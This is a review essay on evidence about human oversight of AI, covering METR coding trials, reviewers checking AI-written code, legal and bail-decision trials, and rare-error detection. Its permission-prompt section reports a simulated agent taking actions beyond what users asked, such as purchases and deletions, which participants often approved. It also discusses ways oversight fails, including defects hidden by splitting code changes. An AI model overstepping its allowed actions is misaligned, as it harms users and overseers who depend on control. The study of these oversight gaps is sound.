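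An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks, two of which suit AI extremely well:

| | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight routine tasks | 800 minutes | 760 minutes | −5% |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 800 minutes | 160 minutes | −80% |
| All ten tasks | 1,600 minutes | 920 minutes | −42.5% |

If she submits only the routine tasks, the trial will show that AI saves her 5% of her time, when it saves her more than 40%. The coin flips are fair, and 5% is correct for the eight tasks she submitted. Collecting more tasks of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 5%. Her choice has changed the estimand from AI's effect on her work to its effect on the tasks she doesn't mind doing by hand.

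The trial's own data contain a hint of this bias. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were of the same kind, leaving them out lowered the average time saving. This effect is limited, because METR reports that withholding involved only a minority of developers and tasks. But the heaviest users of AI, the people one would most want to know about, are among those missing from the data.

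Some developers also submitted tasks and then didn't finish them if the coin flip ruled out AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. This is worse than withholding a task, which at least leaves the two groups comparable, because abandoning one after the flip destroys the balance that randomization created. Suppose the developer in the example submits all ten tasks but gives up on the two big ones whenever she can't use AI. Her finished tasks will average 100 minutes without AI and 92 minutes with it, an apparent saving of 8%. Adjusting for forecast difficulty, as in the first trial, could correct some of this bias. The problem was minor in the first trial, where developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it.

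Coding agents can work through a task largely on their own, which made developers' time hard to measure. If a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something unrelated during the fifty minutes in between, researchers could reasonably count the task as taking either ten minutes or an hour, and the two counts imply very different effects. Some developers told METR that this made their time hard to report.

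METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes rising expectations of AI did more to keep people away, though the lower rate probably contributed. Because pay and expectations both changed between the trials, nobody can tell how many of the missing developers would have come back for $150.

Even in a clean comparison of times, the work might not have been equal. Some developers reported that the quality of their finished code differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The 18% time saving among returning developers could therefore come from better models, lighter checking or chance.

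### What could replace the group without AI?

METR has listed six ways to continue studying the question, and each has drawbacks. Three would keep a group without AI. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade participants to follow the rules. But a short experiment can't show how people work over months, and developers who now rarely code by hand may be out of practice, which would make AI look more useful than it once was. Another option is to randomize whole developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing. This gives developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but it makes joining even less attractive to people who like AI and requires more participants to detect the same effect.

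A fixed-task experiment gives everyone the same task, to do either with or without AI. This prevents participants from withholding tasks that suit AI, but researchers must pick a task that resembles real work, and METR had designed its first trial to avoid having to do that. An earlier experiment found developers were 56% faster with AI, but the task was to build a very basic web server, and the AI models' training data probably included many examples of these.

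METR has since piloted a version of this design that drops the group without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it worked 1.8 times as fast. People will readily join such a trial, since everyone gets a capable model. But it measures the gain from one model to the next on a single task, and cannot show how either compares with working without AI.

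Other proposals avoid random assignment, such as observing how people already work. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand, and the estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had spent.

The analysis treats those figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff member, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight code changes. The transcripts also contain only tasks for which people chose to use AI, so tasks that suit AI are overrepresented. Those tasks were missing from the second trial, so the trial likely understates the gain, while the transcripts likely overstate it.

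Questionnaires cost even less. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent believed AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure. Looking back to March 2025, when the first trial was recording a slowdown, respondents put the figure at 1.3 times. They were different people from the trial's developers and were estimating value rather than speed, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but the survey relies on the kind of comparison that those developers got wrong. METR itself doubts that the gains are as large as respondents reported. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured.

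The last proposal is to test AI agents on tasks without human participants. This avoids the recruitment problem, but it can't show anything about human oversight.

Losing the group without AI undermines assistance trials, but it is less of a problem for oversight-design trials, where everyone uses the AI and developers who refuse to work without it can take part. Some of the same failures could still occur in a milder form. If half the tasks require a tedious checklist, developers may keep urgent work out of the trial or abandon tasks that require the checklist. A trial should therefore report how many tasks developers withheld and how many they left unfinished in each group.

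### Do reviewers catch defects in AI-written code?

Few randomized trials have measured this. Rahman and colleagues compare eight earlier studies of how people trust, check or review AI-generated code. Several are interviews or analyses of past reviews, and others test people writing or repairing code. Only one measured whether reviewers accepted correct and incorrect changes.

That experiment is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), in which Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. The researchers knew whether the revision was correct, and they varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

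The result for the label resembles that of the chest X-ray experiment, where doctors followed wrong advice about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist. Two smaller studies of code did find differences. Rahman and colleagues describe one with 28 students in which knowing that a language model had written the code led to more checking and better repairs. In the other, with 37 students, reviewers accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author, though the machine was a repair tool that predated language models. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read short Python files in which some passages were labeled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Eye tracking can show whether a label changes how people read, but people can look straight at a defect without recognizing it.

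A label alone is probably too weak to rely on for oversight. Complexity is a more promising target because a company can reduce it, for example by having its agents submit simpler changes, but the experiment doesn't show that this would work. If an agent splits one complicated change into five simple ones, a defect may lie in how the five fit together, and a reviewer who looks at them one by one might never see it. A trial could test this by randomizing whether changes are split and counting the defects that get through.

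Surveys suggest that reviewers are already careful with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries about human-written and AI-written changes. About 61% reported demanding more evidence before approving AI-written changes. The share who would block a change while they still had doubts was 19.4% for human-written changes and 43.9% for AI-written ones.

Records of actual reviews are less reassuring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects in AI research and development. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. On changes with no trace of AI, they were writing 46% as many.

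These data do not prove that reviewers have become careless, because reviewers may have less to say if the code has improved, and comments per line will fall if AI produces longer code. The fall on changes without traces of AI also suggests that something besides AI authorship is involved, unless much of the AI use went undetected. Still, a company with only the survey might conclude that its reviewers had tightened their standards. To find out whether they catch more or fewer defects, it would have to give them changes with known defects.

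Software is a convenient field for such a trial because a company can plant defects in a copy of its code, send the changes through its normal review and remove the defects before the code reaches customers. Researchers can also measure speed and quality separately. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 professional developers who reviewed code with or without an automatically generated review, was designed to measure the issues they identified, the time they took and their confidence. If a trial with planted defects recorded all three, it could show whether reviewers using a faster method also missed more defects, and whether they realized it.

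### Do people stop an agent that oversteps?

Coding agents also run commands, delete files and send data, and many ask for permission first. Approving or refusing these requests is a direct form of oversight, but there is very little evidence on how well developers do it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, found no earlier work on how developers decide about individual requests from coding agents.

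The closest evidence comes from people who aren't programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent that handles email, purchases and personal files. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another had an AI model review each one. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

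The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that decided on every action (interval 8.1 to 32.1). Calculated from Yan's counts, the share blocked was about 40% with standing rules, 54% with the AI reviewer and 60% with approval of every action. The gap of about six points between the last two groups could easily be chance. Most of the actions the user needed went through in all three groups, so the group that decided on every action didn't block more excessive actions by refusing everything.

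The rules mostly failed because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and then tended to say yes when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves. They approved such actions more readily than people in the other groups, perhaps because they assumed their rules had already screened out anything dangerous. Yan's three designs differ in several ways at once, so the study can't confirm that explanation.

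Even the best group let through about four in ten excessive actions, although the agent overstepped in seven of its 18 actions and participants had to decide on each one. Developers may do better because they understand what a command does, or worse because they approve far more commands in a day. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a method that could help to find out. Its participants watched a recording of an AI agent working on a website, letting it play to approve the agent's actions and skipping ahead to object. That experiment compared people overseeing an agent with people doing the tasks themselves. Researchers could instead show every participant the same recording of a coding agent and vary only how it asks for permission. Any difference in catch rates would then come from the people and the way the system asked them.

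## What have trials in law and in decisions about people shown?

Legal writing seldom has one right answer, so researchers can't test reviewers as easily as in software, where they can plant a defect and see whether a reviewer finds it. Instead, they have mostly had law students write documents with or without AI and then graded the results. These are assistance trials, so they show only indirectly whether anyone catches the AI's mistakes.

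Three of the trials come from overlapping teams that include Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested GPT-4. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that bases its answers on sources it retrieves. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

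| AI tested | Students | Quality of the work with AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59 | Significantly better on one task of four | 12% to 32% less time |
| o1-preview and Vincent AI | 127 | Significantly better with both tools | Productivity up 50% to 130% on five tasks of six |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 100 | 50% to 70% better on the first memo | Faster on the first memo |

In the GPT-4 trial, run in the summer of 2023, every student wrote a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. The researchers randomly assigned one group of students to use GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other to use it for the handbook and the memo. The graders didn't know who had used AI. GPT-4 raised contract scores by 0.24 points on a four-point scale (interval 0.07 to 0.41), but the score differences on the other three tasks were not statistically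 significant. On the complaint and the contract, where GPT-4 helped most, weaker students gained more than stronger ones.

The newer tools did better. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that 127 students from Minnesota and the University of Michigan worked with o1-preview, with Vincent AI or without AI. Both tools raised the quality of the work, especially on complex tasks such as writing a persuasive letter. If quality had stayed the same, a productivity gain of 130% would mean finishing in 43% of the time. Comparing the two trials doesn't show how much AI improved between GPT-4 and o1-preview, because the tasks and students also differed.

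### Invented citations

Lawyers worry most about AI that makes up cases. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning*, a consultant's blog post, lists several lawyers who relied on AI and were later fined or suspended by courts.

The trials offer little evidence on how often students fail to catch an invented citation. Choi and colleagues don't report a count of invented citations in their results, and their tasks gave GPT-4 few chances to invent any, because only the handbook section required students to find the law themselves. Students in the Gemini trial worked from a packet of five sources, which also left little opportunity for invented cases.

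Schwarcz and colleagues looked for hallucinations, meaning false or invented content. They report that work done with Vincent AI had no more of them than work done without AI. They do not claim this for o1-preview, which they credit with deeper analysis.

That result is reassuring for a law firm choosing a tool, but it doesn't show that the students were good overseers. A final document may contain no fabrications because the AI produced none or because the student removed them. To measure how often students caught fabrications, researchers would have to save the AI's answers, count the fabrications in them and see how many reached the finished work.

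### Did the students understand the law?

A lawyer who doesn't understand an area of law will have trouble noticing when an AI gets it wrong, so AI could weaken oversight by doing the reading for her. The GPT-4 trial provides only weak evidence on this. When Choi and colleagues asked students how useful GPT-4 had been on each of four tasks, the students' ratings ranked the tasks in the same order as the measured effects on quality. The students didn't know their grades, so they seem to have judged AI's effect on their own work better than METR's developers did. But with only four tasks, a random order would match one time in 24. Knowing that GPT-4 is more useful for contracts than for memos is also much easier than knowing which sentence of a memo is wrong.

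Bednar and colleagues tested understanding directly. They expected students who used AI at the start of a project to do worse once it was taken away, and they registered this prediction in advance. The project concerned restrictions that stay attached to a piece of personal property when its owner sells it, a subject few students would know. It had four stages, which Midwest Frontier AI describes in detail:

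1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read the five sources and write a memo setting out the legal rule. A randomly chosen half used Gemini.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone wrote a second memo applying the rule to new facts, without AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The prediction was wrong. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the students who had used AI wrote much better first memos, and better second memos after losing access to it. They did no worse on the multiple-choice comprehension questions.

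In the American Arbitration Association interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*, Schwarcz says it is very clear that students with AI did better on the second memo because they understood the rule better and could therefore apply it better. His evidence is that their advantage disappears once the analysis adjusts for the quality of the first memo.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the AI group had better notes. Midwest Frontier AI points out that students could consult their first memo while writing the second. The AI group had written their first memo with Gemini's help. The adjustment would remove their advantage whether it came from better notes or better understanding, so it can't show which was responsible. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test because students answered them without their notes, but the reported finding there is only that AI did no harm, and six questions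 could easily miss a modest loss. Repeating the trial with the first memos taken away, or with everyone given the same one, could settle the matter.

Time pressure on the students without AI may also explain some of the advantage. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning* (2026), a reader objected that these students had too little time to absorb the sources. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages and that they used an average of 69.46 of their 75 minutes, which he took as a sign that they had enough time. An average that close to the limit could just as well mean that many ran out of time. The reader put the AI group's average at 61 minutes.

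The finding most relevant to oversight came from the revision stage, where weak memos improved when students revised them with Gemini but strong ones got worse. If good writers accept edits that blur their meaning, they are failing to oversee the AI even on the text they know best. Schwarcz suspects fatigue and haste, since students had only 20 minutes at the end of a three-hour session, but he calls this speculation.

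The decline may be partly a statistical artifact. Grades depend partly on luck, and students with the best grades have usually been luckier than average. If someone graded the same memos again, the top ones would tend to score a little lower and the bottom ones a little higher. A control group that revised without AI would show how much of the pattern this explains, but every student used Gemini at this stage.

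### What student samples leave out

Researchers test law students because they cost less than lawyers and are willing to spend an afternoon on an experiment. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that he would like to test experienced lawyers but can't afford to pay a hundred of them for three hours. The students come from selective law schools, and those in the GPT-4 trial had volunteered for a study of AI, so they may be more capable and more comfortable with technology than most lawyers.

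More importantly, a student has no client and no law license at risk. She usually works in an area of law that is new to her, so she has to take much of the AI's answer on trust. A specialist may notice at once that a case doesn't support the AI's claim. But a specialist with forty open matters may check less than a student whom researchers are paying to do well. Student trials can't show which of these effects is larger.

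The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, describes early evidence from a three-month randomized trial by the economist David Autor and colleagues with 133 practicing patent lawyers at 11 firms. AI raised the quality of the lawyers' work by about a third of a standard deviation, and junior lawyers gained the most. But when the researchers took the AI away, senior lawyers held almost all of the remaining advantage. From the Minnesota trial alone, a firm might have expected its junior lawyers to keep their gains.

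*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to be the registration for the same trial, describes asking lawyers to criticize existing drafts as well as write new ones. Criticizing a draft is much closer to oversight than writing one, so the results from that task could be more useful here than the results on quality.

### Do a person and an AI together beat either alone?

A court or company can leave a decision to a person, leave it to an AI, or show the AI's recommendation to a person who decides. Assistance trials usually compare people deciding alone with people who see the recommendation. But oversight is worthwhile only if people who see the recommendation also do better than the AI alone, or prevent errors that matter more than the average one.

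*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) compared all three. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the company, but it must first check the company's paperwork. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests for these default judgments a year from debt collectors, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 requests that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

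Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. Each student then reviewed 12 real cases against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group of the students also saw recommendations from an AI system built on GPT-4.1, each supported by quotations from the filings. Three trained assistants had already reviewed every case independently, and the majority view among them counted as the correct answer.

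Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 25.9% less time. The table shows the five requirements on which unaided students made the most errors.

| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the suit came in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
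| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amounts requested match the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Most of the improvement came from the AI. Students working with it scored one to three points higher than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, and lower on the last one in the table. Worledge and colleagues did not show that these differences were statistically significant. On this evidence, the students' review added a little accuracy at best.

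The trial also shows how people handled mistakes the AI made itself, whereas most of the medical trials had to plant mistakes. Students caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations. But students without the AI were right more often on the same requirements in the same cases, so the bad advice did mislead some students. The AI still raised accuracy overall because its good advice corrected more student errors than its bad advice caused.

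These results are less certain than their very small *p*-values suggest, because the 204 case reviews in each group are not independent. Each person reviewed 12 cases, so each group's reviews came from 17 people, although 66 students took part.

Also, only 11 of the 204 reviews involved a defect serious enough that the case should have been rejected. Unaided students rejected eight of these (73%), and students with the AI rejected nine (82%). The larger gains came from accepting sound claims that unaided students had wrongly rejected and from noticing when a company asked for more money than it was entitled to.

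The quotations may be important, since a reviewer can check a quoted line faster than she can search 55 pages for it. However, students saw either both the recommendations and the quotations or neither, so the comparison can't show how much the quotations helped. Worledge and colleagues mention an earlier trial with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone changed neither time nor quality. That fits the idea that AI helps more when it points people to the source than when it replaces the source, but the earlier trial used a different task and tool.

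### Why bail decisions are hard to grade

The students' decisions on debt cases could be marked right or wrong because the answers were in the files. A judge deciding on bail has to predict what a defendant will do if released, and if the judge detains the defendant, no one can observe whether that prediction was right.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, analyzed a randomized trial of AI advice that Dane County, Wisconsin, ran in real bail hearings. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail, which the person has to pay to go free. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, which is a simple scoring system and not a chatbot. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risk that the person will miss court,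 commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

Grading a judge ideally requires counting two kinds of error. One is a mistaken release, where someone given a signature bond is then arrested for a new crime. The other is needless bail, where someone given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Court records show mistaken releases but not needless bail, because nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

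The selective labels problem arises when a decision-maker's choices determine which cases have a known outcome (the label), and the cases without one are not a random sample. If a judge sets bail for the people who seem most dangerous, the people released will be arrested less often than the others would have been, so their records are a poor basis for predicting what the others would have done. Researchers could try to match people on age, charge and criminal record, but the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the data.

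### How randomization gets around the missing outcomes

A trial in Dane County randomized, case by case, whether the judge saw the recommendation. This lets researchers calculate whether seeing it led to more or fewer errors, though not what any individual would have done.

Suppose the judge hears 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it, and the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

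| | Without the score | With the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested for a new crime | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Released, not arrested | 550 | 520 | −30 |
| Given cash bail | 300 | 350 | +50 |

Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. With the score, the judge released 30 fewer of these people, so 30 more of them must have been given cash bail needlessly. This holds even though nobody can tell how many of the 300 people given cash bail without the score, or of the 350 given it with the score, would have stayed out of trouble.

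Per 1,000 cases, mistaken releases fell by 20 and needless bail rose by 30. The score therefore caused a net increase of 10 errors, or one percentage point, even though neither error rate is known.

In general, if a case of needless bail is *c* times as bad as a mistaken release:

change in error = change in mistaken releases − *c* × change in correct releases

All the terms on the right can be calculated from court records, but the value of *c* is a moral judgment, and it can reverse the conclusion. At *c* = 1, the score in the example does harm. If needless bail is half as bad as a mistaken release, the result is −20 + 15 = −5, and the score helps.

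The method assumes that the score affects defendants' behavior only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved. The method also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't influence the judge's decisions in others, which is doubtful when the same judge hears cases with and without scores.

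Judging the score on its own is harder because no group in the trial had its bail set by the formula alone. But Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate what the formula would have recommended in every case. When it recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, the records show which was right. When it recommended release and the judge set bail, there is no record of what would have happened if the person had been released, so they calculated the best and worst results that the data allow. The range is fairly narrow because the formula was usually harsher than the judge when the two disagreed.

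### What happened in Dane County?

The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method on interim data. A single judge made the decisions and went against the formula's recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

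The judge's decisions did not measurably improve. The overall error rate was unchanged, and there was no significant difference in mistaken releases or needless bail, either across all defendants or within the groups that the researchers examined separately.

Agreement is therefore a bad measure of whether advice helps. The judges agreed with the tool more often, but there was no detectable change in their errors. The increase in agreement alone would not justify a county in calling the program a success or a civil liberties group in claiming automation bias.

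The small shift in agreement also limits the effect the trial could have found. The judge saw the score in roughly 945 cases. If the score moved the judge only toward its recommendation, the 5.6-point shift means it changed about 53 decisions. Even if every change had been right, the error rate would have fallen by no more than 5.6 points.

The formula alone would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge, with no significant difference in mistaken releases. The judge was clearly preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower ratios, the data don't settle which was better, and the formula was not clearly preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. For non-white defendants, the formula's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's when both kinds of error were counted equally.

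Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, using the information that goes into the risk assessment. Its decisions would also have led to more needless bail than the judge's. This is weak evidence about AI today, because the model is old and had only a short list of facts about each defendant, while the judge had more information.

For this judge and this tool, human review helped, because letting the formula decide would have led to more needless bail. But the judge was about as accurate without the tool, so the county could apparently have had equally good decisions without buying it. A trial that compared only the formula alone with the judge using the formula would have made oversight look valuable, but it could not have shown that the judge did about as well unaided.

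Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that showing the recommendation would do the most good only when nearly every risk indicator was high, and that even a policy of showing it only in those cases would have cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

It is unclear how far these results apply elsewhere. Another judge might defer to the score far more, or have more to learn from it. The definition of a correct decision is also narrow. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would otherwise have been arrested again, even if bail would not have prevented the crime, and it leaves out the harm a few weeks in jail can do to someone's job or family.

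### Can overseers stop an AI from discriminating?

Discrimination can also be hard to detect when a hiring manager checks an AI's recommendations one at a time. If the AI favors men over equally qualified women, each recommendation may look reasonable, because the man usually has some relevant strengths. The discrimination shows only across many decisions.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination by AI. In the experiment, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions, both of which the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk uses of AI. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair.

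The experiment's central finding is that overseers were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Summaries of the experiment differ on whether the overseers followed the AI or ignored it, but the finding is compatible with both. The overseers could have accepted 90% of the recommendations from both systems, which would be too trusting, or 30% from both, which would be too dismissive. Either way, their decisions to accept or reject would not have depended on whether the AI was fair.

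In signal detection terms, this resembles a *d′* of zero, where the catch rate equals the false rejection rate. The match isn't exact, because a discriminatory AI still makes many sound recommendations, and overseers are right to follow those. A more precise measure would compare how often overseers rejected the recommendations that the AI would have reversed if the applicant had belonged to another group.

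Researchers can identify those recommendations without an overseer by changing details about the applicant and running the AI again. Worledge and colleagues tested their court assistant in a similar way, replacing the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that readers would associate with different races and genders. The AI's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. A company can run such a test on thousands of applications before anyone uses the system, so it is much more likely to find a pattern of discrimination than a manager who sees each applicant once.

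The professionals' choices were less biased by gender with the fair AI, but they still reflected their own biases. Fixing the AI therefore helped more than relying on people to notice that it was unfair, though a reviewer who rejects a fair recommendation can reintroduce discrimination.

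## Do results from written cases hold in real deployment?

The professionals in the hiring and lending study, like most of the people in the trials above, made their decisions in an experiment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, criticizes research on overseeing AI as mostly conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and therefore disconnected from how people oversee AI at work.

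A written case is a convenient test because everyone gets the same facts and the researchers know the right answer. But it leaves out much of what shapes a doctor's work. No patient is harmed if she is wrong, and nobody will ask her to account for it later. She has no queue of patients waiting and no nurse interrupting her. She also can't examine the patient again or order a blood test if she doubts the AI's diagnosis, as she could in a clinic.

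These omissions can bias the results in different directions. Low stakes may make participants less careful than they are at work, while a quiet, uninterrupted hour may make them more careful. Without further tests, participants lose the best way to settle a disagreement with the AI, which could make oversight look worse than it is.

Simulated consultations can restore some of what written cases lack, such as the chance to question the patient freely. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients. With an AI assistant listening in, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. But they worked in a quiet place without reference books, on cases chosen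 for their difficulty. The researchers call the study a stress test, not an estimate of how well the assistant would work in ordinary care.

When the assistant was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who couldn't see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, so many of the mistakes that look like deference to AI are ones physicians would have made anyway. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

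### How much does the AI's error rate matter?

Most vignette trials are least realistic in how often the AI is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 20 radiology residents who read 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Half of the estimates were misleading, and no hospital would keep software that misled its doctors that often. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one.

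An invented example shows how much the error rate can change the result. Suppose right advice adds 10 percentage points to a doctor's accuracy and wrong advice costs 20. If *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, then:

net effect = 10(1 − *e*) − 20*e* = 10 − 30*e*

In a trial where half the advice is wrong, the AI will lower doctors' accuracy by 5 points, but in a hospital where 2% of the advice is wrong, the same AI will raise the same doctors' accuracy by 9.4 points. The AI improves accuracy overall as long as it is wrong less than a third of the time.

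This calculation, called reweighting, takes the separate effects of right and wrong advice from a trial and weights them by how often each kind of advice occurs in the new setting. For the early-stage residents, it gives an accuracy of 76.7% if 2% of the estimates are misleading, compared with 61.3% in the experiment. Reweighting is possible only if the trial reports results for right and wrong advice separately.

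Reweighting also assumes that the effects of correct and wrong advice stay the same when the AI's error rate changes, but doctors may check an AI less when it rarely fails. Suppose that wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 40 points when it is rare, instead of 20. At a 2% error rate, the net gain falls only from 9.4 points to 9.0. But in 10,000 cases, 200 of them with wrong advice, the AI causes 80 extra mistakes instead of 40. A hospital can therefore reweight fairly safely to estimate average accuracy, but not to estimate how many AI errors its doctors will catch.

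### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in people who search X-rays for tumors or luggage for weapons. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect also appears when targets are less rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate, after subtracting false alarms, fell from 58% when half the images contained a target to 40% when a tenth did.

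In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this also happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing the planted cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, knowing it was a study.

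The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the study session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. False alarms rose from 20% at work to 27% in the session, though that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in other ways besides how common cancer was, so the experiment can't prove that rarity caused the extra misses. A better-controlled test is hard to arrange, because adding many cancers to a real clinic's workload would reveal the experiment, and reading thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory would take too long.

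*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, covers more controlled experiments and supports rarity as the cause. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items, *d′*, did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

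All this research tested how people look for rare tumors or weapons, not rare AI mistakes, so applying it to oversight is an inference. If the results also hold for AI mistakes, a trial that plants errors in half the outputs will overstate the catch rate in deployment, where a reviewer may see very few serious errors. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. If an AI missed one in ten of those, a radiologist checking its work would encounter such a miss three or four times in 10,000 mammograms.

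Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after each image whether they had been right. People who oversee AI seldom find out so quickly, so the effect on them may be weaker than in the laboratory. When people sort items into vague categories without feedback, they can do the opposite and stretch a category as clear examples of it become rare. As the AI improves, a reviewer looking for hidden bugs might therefore miss a larger share of them, while one judging whether summaries are "misleading" might start to object to trivial flaws.

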